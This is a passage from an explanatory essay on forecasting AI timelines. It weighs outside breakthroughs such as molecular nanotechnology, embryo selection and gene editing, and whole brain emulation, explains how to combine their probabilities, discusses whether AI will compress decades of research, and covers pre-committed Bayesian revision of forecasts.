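Very small machines might also record from far more neurons than today's electrodes can, and perhaps do less damage to brain tissue. These improvements would not make people think faster, so the main doubt about implants for healthy users would remain.

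### Is design the bottleneck?

AI could also speed up the development of nanotechnology. If the hard part is designing the machines, a very capable AI might solve the problem quickly. Drexler gives this view some support by describing the goal as systems engineering, which needs a coordinated design more than separate discoveries. Battelle and the Foresight Nanotech Institute also considered modeling and design software critical.

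Designs for molecular nanotechnology have been ahead of laboratory work for decades. *Nanosystems* appeared in 1992. By 2009 Lewis thought current engineering could nearly design a full nanofactory, assuming a first fabricator that nobody knew how to make. Jones told Open Philanthropy that progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard. If a project needs ten years of design and 30 years of experiments, instant design only shortens it from 40 years to 30. Finishing in five years would also require the experiments to go six times as fast.

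This calculation understates what AI could do because it treats design and experiment as separate. If one design in 100 works, researchers need 100 attempts on average to find a good one. An AI whose designs work one time in ten would cut that to ten attempts, eliminating 90% of the experiments. Protein researchers already benefit this way, since they can check a predicted shape before making the protein.

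That success may not carry over to Drexler's hard, dry machines. AlphaFold learned from many protein structures that scientists had already measured. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable record of successes and failures, so an AI would have to rely on physical simulation or run many of the experiments itself. The case for AI as a shortcut is therefore much stronger for protein machines than for the more powerful diamond ones.

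If AI did make the whole process fast, nanotechnology would arrive too late to affect when that AI is developed, so predicting it would add little to an AI forecast. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* makes the related point that a system able to automate science to this extent would already be transformative. Nanotechnology might then greatly increase what AI could do in the physical world.

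## Could genetic selection or brain emulation change the timelines?

Genetic selection already exists in a simple form. People having in vitro fertilization (IVF) can screen embryos for the genetic likelihood of diabetes or cancer, and for traits such as height and educational attainment. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* notes that this isn't standard care, and that professional societies have warned it isn't ready for fertility clinics. Whole brain emulation is much further from use, but it would have a larger effect if it worked, because people could copy an emulated researcher like any other software.

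### What embryo selection can gain

Traits such as intelligence depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Geneticists estimate these effects by comparing the DNA of large numbers of people, and add them up into a polygenic score:

score = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *x* is the number of copies of a variant that an embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and *b* is the variant's estimated effect. The parents choose the embryo with the highest score.

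IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

gain = 15 × *i*(*n*) × √(*R*²/2)

*R*² is the share of the variation between people that the score predicts. The formula halves it because siblings differ less in their genes than strangers do. The term *i*(*n*) is how many standard deviations above the average the best of *n* random draws is expected to be. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

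*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, estimates that common variants could explain at least 33% of the variation in intelligence scores. At that level, selecting the best of ten embryos would add at most about nine points. A real genetic score would predict less, because geneticists know each variant's effect only roughly. The table compares that limit with a hypothetical genetic score that predicts 5% of the variation.

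| Embryos | Gain if the score predicts 5% | Gain if it predicts 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 15.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 19.7 |

To double the gain from selecting the best of ten embryos, parents would need nearly 600 embryos or a genetic score that predicts four times as much of the variation.

Both columns overstate the gain, because many embryos never lead to a birth. If each of ten embryos has a 40% chance of leading to a birth, and the parents try them in order of their scores, the gain falls from 9.4 points to about 5.9. According to *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening*, scores predict best in populations like the ones geneticists studied, and are less useful for individuals than for populations. Part of a score's apparent accuracy can also come from differences between families, such as income, which don't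 help parents choose between their own embryos.

The gain also depends on how parents use the score. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) reached this conclusion for disease risk in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*. In the IQ example, discarding the worst of ten embryos and picking one of the others at random would give only a ninth of the gain from picking the best. In *What's the use?*, a commentary on that work, Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021) interpreted the theory as predicting few benefits from this kind of screening. Clinical results can't settle the question yet because, according to *Foretelling the Future*, most of the data come from modeling.

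Selection at the nine-point limit would make scores above 145 roughly four to six times as common among the selected children. If 1% of parents used it, the number of people with such scores in that generation would rise by only 3–5%. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, similarly concludes that selection alone may have "significant (but likely not drastic)" impacts over the next 50 years.

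### Eggs from ordinary cells and large-scale editing

IVF produces few embryos because doctors can collect only a limited number of eggs. Biologists hope to make eggs from ordinary cells, such as skin cells, by first turning them into stem cells. Researchers have bred mice this way. A human version would have to produce eggs with the right chromosomes, and parents would want evidence that the resulting children are healthy.

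Selecting from a hundred embryos instead of ten would raise the gain by only 63%, whatever the accuracy of the score. Repeating the process could raise it much more. Shulman and Bostrom note that large effects could accumulate over several generations, which would normally take a century or so. If laboratories could make eggs and sperm from the cells of a selected embryo, they could combine them into new embryos and select again within months. Five rounds at nine points each would add 45 points. That sum is too simple, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation, and nobody knows whether the scores still work for combinations of variants that no living person has. The cells could also pick up harmful changes in each round.

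Germline editing would change the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the child and any descendants inherit the change. It could add variants that neither parent carries. But each variant has such a small effect on IQ that an editor would need to make many changes. If each edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of nine points would take 45 edits. If each edit also had a 1% chance of causing serious damage, an embryo would have a 64% chance of avoiding serious damage across all 45.

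Editing also requires knowing which variants cause a trait, while selection only requires knowing which ones predict it. A variant may predict a trait merely because people tend to inherit it along with the variant that causes the difference. Editing that predictive variant would not change the trait. If only one in five of the chosen variants were causal, the nine points would take 225 edits, and only about 10% of embryos would escape damage.

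### The wait for the children to grow up

Laboratory advances in genetic selection would not shorten the time a child takes to grow up. An embryo selected in 2027 would become a 20-year-old in about 2048 and might finish a doctorate in the mid-2050s. A breakthrough in 2030 could put genetic selection a hundred years ahead of its trend and still add no adult researchers before 2050.

Forecasters who expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 can therefore ignore genetic selection, and so can almost anyone whose median forecast is before 2050. Genetic selection could matter if AI takes much longer. The median forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts leave a 40% chance that AGI, by the panel's strict definition, won't have arrived by 2065. By then, people born in the 2030s would be old enough to do research.

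A test on adult siblings could avoid this wait and show how well selection works. Geneticists could take pairs of siblings whose genetic scores predict a five-point difference in IQ and check whether the measured difference averages five points. If a score predicted, say, 20% of the variation in IQ in such a test, and laboratories could make healthy human eggs in large numbers, forecasters would have good reason to raise their estimates of human ability in the second half of the century. For repeated selection or editing, the equivalent evidence would be healthy animals whose traits had shifted by the predicted amount.

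### Scanning, interpretation and simulation

Brain emulation starts with a scan, in which researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each one. Software then interprets the images by tracing every neuron from slice to slice, finding the synapses (the connections between neurons) and estimating how each neuron behaves. Finally, a computer simulates the activity spreading through the network, ideally with a body and surroundings to respond to.

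*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a roadmap for emulating a brain on a computer. It distinguishes several levels of detail at which someone might copy a brain, from networks of neurons down to individual molecules, and estimates the computing requirements. Nobody knows which level would capture everything the brain needs to function without wasting computing power.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned these prerequisites into a probability distribution. The last one to be met sets the date:

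arrival = the latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

His program drew random values for each part and repeated the calculation 100,000 times:

- The hardware is ready in the first year when computing power per dollar, multiplied by the project's budget, reaches the requirement. The budget lies between $1 million and $1 billion, and the requirement depends on a randomly chosen level of detail.
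- Large-scale scanning research starts at some point within 30 years and takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten.
- The neuroscience starts at the same time as the scanning research, but its duration has a standard deviation of 30 years.

In the model's runs where brain emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, with a 25% chance by 2053, 75% by 2080 and only 2.4% before 2040. In the other 20% of runs, computers never became powerful enough. Including those runs lowers the chance by 2064 to 40% and moves the median to about 2072. Sandberg warns against taking the 20% figure seriously. The model assumes that emulation is possible in principle.

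An earlier version used different data on computing costs and gave a median of 2059, although its outlook for computers was more pessimistic. That median left out the 51% of runs that never reached emulation, which removed many of the scenarios that needed the most computing power. Across all runs, the chance of emulation by 2059 was only about 25%. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson objected that the model made computing costs approach a permanent floor by about 2040. Sandberg responds to this kind of worry in the later version by also trying a curve without a floor, and concludes that other curves and data don't change the picture drastically. He describes the results as mostly a combination of his own guesses.

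### Why emulation could come suddenly

In Sandberg's main results, hardware was the last piece to arrive in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If hardware comes last, people get plenty of warning, because emulations of small animals work years before anyone can afford a human one. If neuroscience comes last, the field may seem stuck for decades and then succeed quickly. By then computers may be cheap enough to run many copies of the first emulation immediately. In a quarter of the cases not limited by hardware, $1 million would pay for billions of emulations, though Sandberg is unsure how plausible such extremes are.

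Computing hardware now looks less likely to be the last requirement for brain emulation to be met. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a 2024 project at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips (GPUs). The simulation ran at 1/120th of natural speed. The researchers had to guess the connections from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron only 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the realistic number. The project showed that computers can run a simulation of roughly this size, but not that anyone knows how to model a human brain accurately.

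A more detailed emulation would need more hardware, but perhaps not an unattainable amount. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay written with the help of an AI model, estimates that a fairly detailed human emulation would need 10,000–40,000 chips like Nvidia's H100. The world's stock at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 18 million. If that level of detail is enough, Sandberg's neuroscience-limited cases and a sudden arrival both deserve more weight than he gave them. If an emulation has to track individual molecules, hardware could still be the obstacle.

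### Progress in mapping brains

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The first, published in 1986, covered the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord (*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*). It contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synapses, the most neurons of any map so far, according to Januszewski and Jain (*A connectomics milestone*, 2026).

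Assuming exponential growth between these two maps, the number of neurons mapped doubled every 4.4 years. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so at this rate a mouse map would arrive around 2064 and a human map around 2110. A mouse map in 2033 would be about 31 years ahead of this trend, easily enough to count as a discontinuity. If the trend instead starts from the 25,000 neurons mapped by 2020, the doubling time is 2.2 years, and the same mouse map would still be 12 years ahead.

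That jump is a serious possibility. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, which Schons summarizes, estimated that a mouse brain map would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's mistakes. Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years could be enough. One reason is PATHFINDER, Google software that he says reduces human correction about 80-fold. That would cut the Wellcome estimate for correction to roughly $90–260 million. Reaching $100 million in total would also require much cheaper imaging, which Schons expects from expansion microscopy. In this technique, researchers swell the tissue with a polymer so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes.

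The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue so far covers one cubic millimeter, about 0.2% of the brain. The largest human sample is about the same size, roughly a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*). Schons guesses that a first complete human map would cost about $100 billion with today's equipment.

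### Why a map isn't an emulation

Scientists have had the worm's wiring map for 40 years, but nobody has a faithful emulation of the worm. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a map shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not how strong those synapses are, how long signals take or how each neuron responds to its inputs.

The best-known fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, fills these gaps with a drastic simplification. Every neuron behaves identically, and the input to neuron *i* is

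input = *c* × (*A*ᵢ₁*s*₁ + *A*ᵢ₂*s*₂ + …)

where *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with a minus sign if they inhibit it, and *s*ⱼ is neuron *j*'s activity. The modelers chose the single constant *c* by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that sense sugar, the model predicted much of the activity involved in feeding. So a map contains a lot of information about function, at least for simple reflexes. But the model can't learn, and hunger and hormones don't affect it.

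Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the original, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but it would have to invent any childhood memory that the diary left out. An emulation would have the same memories as the writer, including any gaps.

Learning may be the hardest part to copy. A simulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for minutes, but it couldn't form lasting memories. To find the rules for how synapses change, researchers would like to follow the same ones for days, but the methods that show synapses in full detail destroy the tissue. Researchers have made some progress on small circuits. Januszewski and Jain describe a study of the elephantnose fish that combined a wiring map with other data to explain how one circuit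 learns to predict sensations.

### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly." A video showed a virtual fly walking toward food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. According to the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. Every 15 milliseconds, the software reads a few of the model's output neurons and converts their activity into commands such as "turn" or "groom." Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs.

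The brain model therefore chose among a few actions but didn't work out how to perform them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that three simple rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Eon's model also left out the roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord that a real fly uses to coordinate its movements. This is a large omission. Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026) reports another fly-mapping team's finding that local circuits in the relevant body parts control many behaviors.

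Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington made the same point with an experiment. They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body, trained a network to translate between the two, and got the fly to walk. They called their creation *The digital sphinx*. Worms have no legs, so realistic walking can't show that the brain model is right. Peer reviewers agreed with the warning but criticized the experiment for lacking controls, such as a worm brain with shuffled connections. One reviewer said the worm's circuits may have supplied a useful rhythm, so the result might not be completely meaningless.

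Shiu, who now works at Eon, conceded that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy" (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, The Transmitter). Eon still plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years (*Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, The Decoder). That would require about 500 times as many neurons and a wiring map that doesn't exist yet.

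The new male fly map includes the nerve cord, and within days of its release people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations he could check didn't show a working loop from the senses to movement. The fly in one music game had learned only one song and hardly used its eyes.

### Dates and decisive results

Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a larval fish, in three to eight years. If that works, he expects a mouse brain emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, so his range for humans runs to about 2100. The first human emulation would probably combine data from many people rather than copy one person.

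None of these dates affects a forecast of superhuman AI researchers in the late 2020s. Advanced AI could speed up emulation, but Schons doubts it would transform the whole process, because much of the work involves handling tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* similarly estimates that a human emulation would take at least six months, and probably more than a year, even with superintelligent help and about $10 billion of equipment.

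Emulation deserves some weight in AI forecasts centered on 2050. Sandberg's model gives it about a 20% chance of arriving by 2053, counting the runs in which it never succeeds. The first emulations might still add little research. If each needs 20,000 chips, all the AI chips that forecasters expect to exist by the end of 2027 could run only about 5,000 emulations, about as many as the staff of a large university.

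A bigger wiring map would justify changing forecasts of later maps, but not of emulation, because interpreting a map is harder than making one. The best test available soon involves a single larval zebrafish. Researchers recorded about 70,000 of its neurons during behavior and then scanned the same brain, so they can compare the predictions of a model built from the wiring with what those neurons did. A convincing emulation would predict activity in situations the modelers hadn't used for fitting, including when someone switches off chosen neurons, and would do so far better than the same model with shuffled connections.

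Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that an emulation of some small animal passes such a test by 2034, and a 30% chance of a human emulation by 2055 if one does. If a human emulation by 2055 is practically impossible without that earlier success, its overall chance is 15%. A clear pass by 2034 would raise the estimate to 30%, and a mouse emulation that learned new tasks as real mice do would justify a much higher one.

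## Deciding how far to move a forecast

To decide how far an estimated 15% chance of human brain emulation by 2055 should move an AI date, a forecaster has to judge whether emulation would come early enough to matter and how likely it would then be to bring the AI milestone forward. The same is true of every other breakthrough. A short calculation can combine these judgments with the breakthrough's estimated probability.

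### The combined calculation

Choose a milestone and a deadline, and let *B* be the baseline chance of meeting the deadline if nothing unusual happens. For each possible breakthrough, estimate two more numbers. One is *p*, the chance that it happens early enough to have an effect before the deadline. The other is *e*, the chance that it then brings the milestone inside the deadline, in a case where the milestone would otherwise have come later. The new forecast is

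1 − (1 − *B*) × (1 − *p*₁*e*₁) × (1 − *p*₂*e*₂) × …

*p* includes only breakthroughs that happen early enough to have an effect by the deadline. If a breakthrough has a 1% chance of happening in each year from 2027 to 2035 and needs four years to have any effect, only one that happens by the end of 2031 would help meet a 2035 deadline. *p* is therefore about 5%, not 9%.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The baseline chance of some AI milestone by 2035 is 40%. Three of the four possible breakthroughs are outside AI, and the fourth is a jump in AI itself.

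| Breakthrough | *p* | *e* | *p* × *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside breakthrough A | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Outside breakthrough B | 2% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Outside breakthrough C | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| AI jump | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |

The three outside breakthroughs together raise the forecast from 40% to about 41%. The AI jump alone raises it to 44.5%, and all four raise it to 45.4%.

Progress could also slow suddenly. If a slowdown were as likely as the AI jump, it would have a 15% chance of happening. If it then had a 50% chance of pushing the milestone past 2035, it would remove 7.5% of the cases in which the milestone would have arrived in time, and the forecast would fall from 45.4% to 42.0%. With a 40% baseline, the jump alone adds 4.5 points and the slowdown alone subtracts 3, because the milestone is late in more cases than it is on time. If the baseline were above 50%, the slowdown would have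 the larger effect.

After all this work the forecast has moved by two points. Changing one input at a time shows which of them deserves more attention:

| Input changed | Forecast with the lower value | Forecast with the higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 30% or 50% | 33.6% | 50.4% |
| AI jump half or twice as likely | 40.0% | 46.1% |
| Slowdown half or twice as likely | 43.7% | 38.6% |
| All outside breakthroughs half or twice as likely | 41.6% | 42.9% |

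The baseline matters most, and a forecaster can easily change it by ten percentage points by fitting the trend from a different year. Time spent on the baseline is therefore much more useful than time spent refining the probability of a nanotechnology breakthrough.

Someone who disagrees with the result can keep the formula and replace the numbers. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends comparing views this way because correcting someone else's model is easier than building one from scratch. If two people's forecasts differ by 20 points but they use similar values for outside breakthroughs such as brain implants, their disagreement comes mainly from other inputs.

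### Common errors

Forecasters often add a jump that the trend already includes, such as another advance on the scale of reasoning models. If two-thirds of the 15% chance of an AI jump comes from advances of that size, only a 5% chance is left to add, and the example's forecast before the slowdown is 42.5% instead of 45.4%. A baseline taken from a panel needs the same check, because there is nothing to add if the panelists already allowed for jumps.

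Treating linked events as independent can make a forecast too high or too low. If either of two breakthroughs could bring a milestone forward, and each has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 19% if they are independent but only 10% if they always happen together. When a milestone requires several steps, a tendency for those steps to happen together makes the milestone more likely.

The essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* reaches its estimate by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps. A reader objected that some of the steps, such as cheaper AI and a huge expansion of chip and power production, tend to succeed together. The writers agreed, but replied that they had estimated each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. Without that assumption, their 46% for chip production would have been much lower. This is the right method, but it is hard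 to imagine a world in which five unlikely things have already happened and to raise the sixth probability far enough.

A long list of vivid scenarios can also inflate a forecast. Twenty breakthroughs, each with a *p* of 2% and an *e* of 20%, look negligible one by one but together add 4.6 points to the 40% baseline, slightly more than the AI jump does. They also imply a 33% chance that at least one happens in time. At AI Impacts' rate of 0.001 large robust jumps a year per technology, twenty technologies would have about a 16% chance of producing at least one in nine years, and that rate comes from trends picked because they seemed likely to jump. Someone with such a list should decide the total first and then divide it among the scenarios.

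Ignoring the delay between a breakthrough and its effects distorts a forecast most when the technology is slow to take effect. Even if a genetic breakthrough in 2028 were certain, it would contribute nothing to a 2035 milestone, because the children it enhanced would still be in primary school.

### The case that AI would compress decades of research

The calculation so far covers how outside breakthroughs might speed up AI. AI could affect other technologies much more than they affect AI, in which case a forecast for implants or brain emulation depends mostly on when advanced AI arrives.

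MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They start with research effort, the total thinking that people and AI systems put into research. Human effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the computing power needed for the same AI work falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available grows 2.5-fold, so AI's effort grows about 25-fold a year. Once AI's effort matches the human total, overall effort would grow almost as fast as AI's.

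In one model, research effort must nearly double every year for a decade, growing at least 600-fold, to produce a century of progress in that time. The model allows for discoveries becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work when many work at once. A rough check gives a similar number. At 4% a year, effort would grow about 50-fold over a century. Doing the same work in a tenth of the time would take about ten times as much effort, for a total increase of about 500-fold.

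In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, effort grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which their model converts into more than 300 years of progress. They accept that slow experiments and scarce equipment would hold research back, so they raise the required growth to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of the growth they expect.

This allowance is the weakest step, because it assumes that extra thinking can make up for a missing experiment. If a safety study has to follow patients for five years, a thousand times as many researchers can't finish it in two days. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some laboratory work with simulations. They add that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could supply a century of progress even if medicine made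 none. This is a fair defense of their claim about technology as a whole, but it is little help in forecasting implants or molecular machines, which depend on slow experiments.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts that AI would fit 50–100 years of progress in biology and neuroscience into 5–10 years. That period begins with the arrival of "powerful AI," which he defines as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to run as millions of copies.

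Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck, and many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. But a discovery that looks overdue in hindsight may have been one of many equally promising leads at the time, so such delays are weaker evidence than Amodei suggests of how quickly an AI would have picked out the right one.

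Amodei doubts that AI could achieve a century of progress in a single year, since cells grow at their own speed and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, asked how anyone could be confident that a far more intelligent system would find no way around such limits. Nobody can be confident of that, and Amodei expects AI to get around more of these limits over time. But a forecaster who assumes that an unknown method will remove every delay is ignoring the evidence about delays.

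### Experiments, trials and adoption

New drugs now take over a decade to reach the market, according to ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank. Amodei thinks much of this time goes into measuring drugs that barely work, and the statistics partly support him. To detect a benefit of *d* standard deviations reliably, a simple trial needs roughly

16 / *d*²

people in each group. A benefit of 0.1 standard deviations takes 1,600 people per group, while a benefit of one standard deviation takes 16. Regulators can also move faster when a treatment clearly works, as they did with the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which Amodei says took nine months to approve.

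In a later interview he suggested that trials might take one year. Ruxandra Teslo, who works on clinical trial reform, objects in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her best example is osteoporosis, for which researchers have an unusually good animal test. About 84% of osteoporosis drugs that reach the final stage of trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. These final-stage trials still enroll 10,000–16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough to occur. The trials cost up to $1 billion each, and only two new drugs remain in late-stage development.

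Teslo is right about the length of any one trial, but better candidates can still shorten the whole search. Only about 10% of drugs entering trials succeed. If a company tested one drug at a time and each test took five years, it would need 50 years on average to find one that worked. Raising the success rate to 50% would cut the search to ten years with no change in the length of a trial. (Companies test many drugs at once, so the real saving would be smaller.)

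Researchers can test within days whether a device improves memory, sooner than they can tell whether an osteoporosis drug works. But harm may take years to appear, and healthy volunteers have less reason than patients to accept it. Enhancement trials could therefore be small but would probably still be slow.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's effects will take decades even if its abilities improve quickly. They distinguish four stages, each with its own limit on speed: inventing a method, turning it into a product, persuading people to adopt it, and changing institutions to make good use of it. Electric generators took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to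 develop, while the game-playing program AlphaZero learned in hours, because a car that learns by making mistakes can kill people.

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept a high *p* for an AI jump in the calculation above and still give it a low *e*. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their view, because the obstacles are outside the AI.

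How much adoption speed matters depends on the milestone. It barely affects the date of a superhuman AI researcher, because a company can use one internally without waiting for the rest of the economy. It has a large effect on when AI transforms medicine. Human enhancement falls in between. A few thousand researchers could benefit from a good implant long before most people had one, but the device would still have to go through trials. Narayanan and Kapoor call their account the median outcome and give no probabilities, so a forecaster has to estimate the chance that they are wrong.

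### Forecasting augmentation with early and late AI

A forecaster can handle the disagreement more easily by giving a separate date for each possible arrival date of advanced AI. For example, at today's pace, a hypothetical device that improves memory in healthy people would need 20 years of research from 2026 and then ten years of trials and approval, so it would arrive in 2056. Suppose advanced AI makes the remaining research ten times as fast.

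| Advanced AI arrives | Device arrives if trials take as long as now | Device arrives if trials also take half as long |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2042 | 2037 |
| 2045 | 2055 | 2050 |
| After 2056 | 2056 | 2056 |

If trials run at today's speed, AI that arrives in 2030 brings the device forward by 14 years, much less than a tenfold speedup might suggest. AI that arrives in 2045 barely helps, because people will have done nearly all the research by then.

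A single date would hide most of this. Giving the three rows chances of 40%, 30% and 30% would produce an average arrival of 2050 with trials at today's speed, though none of the three cases puts it near that year. If news about AI then raised the chance of the 2030 case to 70% and lowered the other two to 15% each, the average would move to 2046 without any progress in neuroscience.

In the table, the augmentation device comes before advanced AI only in the last row, so it could affect an AI forecast only in the cases where AI is late.

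Forecasters seem to expect some technologies to speed up much less than others. Amodei thinks general improvements in people's cognitive abilities are probably possible and might come from neuroscience within his 5–10 years, but that mind uploading will probably take longer. In November 2025, the forecast on a Metaculus question by will_aldred (2024) was a 1% chance of uploading within five years after AGI. If AGI arrived in 2030 and made all the relevant research ten times as fast, those five years would bring 50 years of progress. In Sandberg's model, the chance of emulation by 2080 is about 60%, counting the runs in which it never arrives. Anyone who accepts both the model and the 1% must think that very little of the work would go ten times as fast.

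A small play-money market, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, gives 38%. This market covers 27 years instead of five and has only seven traders, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show that AGI makes uploading less likely. Assuming no AGI also changes what else is likely to be true. A world without human-level AI in 2053 might be one where governments banned it, or where a war set back science in general, and those causes would affect brain emulation too.

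### Deciding on a revision in advance

After surprising news, people can easily find reasons to change a forecast by whatever amount feels right. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down beforehand what the observation would be, how much more likely it is if the milestone is coming on time than if it isn't, and what the new forecast would be. The ratio of those two likelihoods is the likelihood ratio, and

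new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The 42% forecast from the invented example is equivalent to odds of 0.72 to 1. Suppose that, by the end of 2028, an AI has a 60% chance of completing a month-long research project without human help, with a result that independent experts judge publishable, if the milestone will arrive by 2035, and a 20% chance if it won't. If this happens, the likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 20%, or 3, so the odds rise to 2.2 to 1 and the forecast rises to 68%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 40% divided by 80%, or 0.5, and the forecast falls to 27%.

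These two results, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to the starting forecast. The project has a 37% chance of happening, and 37% of 68 plus 63% of 27 is about 42. A forecaster who plans to raise the forecast on good news but leave it unchanged otherwise has made an error.

A report of an event may also be weaker evidence than the event itself. Suppose the only evidence is a company's own announcement that its AI passed the test, and there was a 20% chance of such an announcement even if no AI had passed. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.9, and the forecast rises only to 58%. Ten articles about the same announcement are still one piece of evidence. Counting two of them separately, each with the original ratio of 3, would wrongly raise the forecast to 87%.

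Forecasters can decide which observations to prepare for by multiplying the size of each possible change by its probability. An event with a 1% chance that would raise the forecast from 42% to 80% changes it by less than one percentage point on average, including the small decrease if the event doesn't happen. The research project changes it by about 19 points on average.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used a measure based on this idea to find better questions about AI risk. They interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters, turned the answers into 75 questions, and asked eight superforecasters how each outcome would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites. A question about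 brain emulation scored 0.23% of the maximum, but that score concerns extinction, so it doesn't show how much emulation would change a timeline. Eight superforecasters are also a very small sample, and no one has yet checked whether they will revise their forecasts as they said they would.

Stating the observations in advance also helps people who disagree. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theoretical arguments. The worried group would become less worried if years of progress passed without any.

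Evidence from forecasting tournaments favors small, frequent revisions. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts, while the weaker ones made rare, large changes or repeated their first answer. The habit may not have made them accurate, since skilled forecasters may also follow the news more closely. An experiment described in Scientific American partly addresses this. Forecasters randomly assigned to an hour of training revised more often, in smaller steps, and were more accurate than the control group, although the training could have improved their accuracy in other ways.

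Small updates are appropriate when evidence arrives in small pieces. But in the example, a likelihood ratio of 3 justifies a change of 26 percentage points, so a forecaster who moved only five points out of habit would be underreacting.

A forecast should sometimes change even when there is no news. The AI jump in the example has a 15% chance of happening over nine years. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2031 and its yearly chance is constant, it has only about a 7% chance of happening in the last four years. The forecaster should also subtract any years the jump would need to take effect from the time remaining, so its contribution to the 2035 forecast will reach zero before the deadline.
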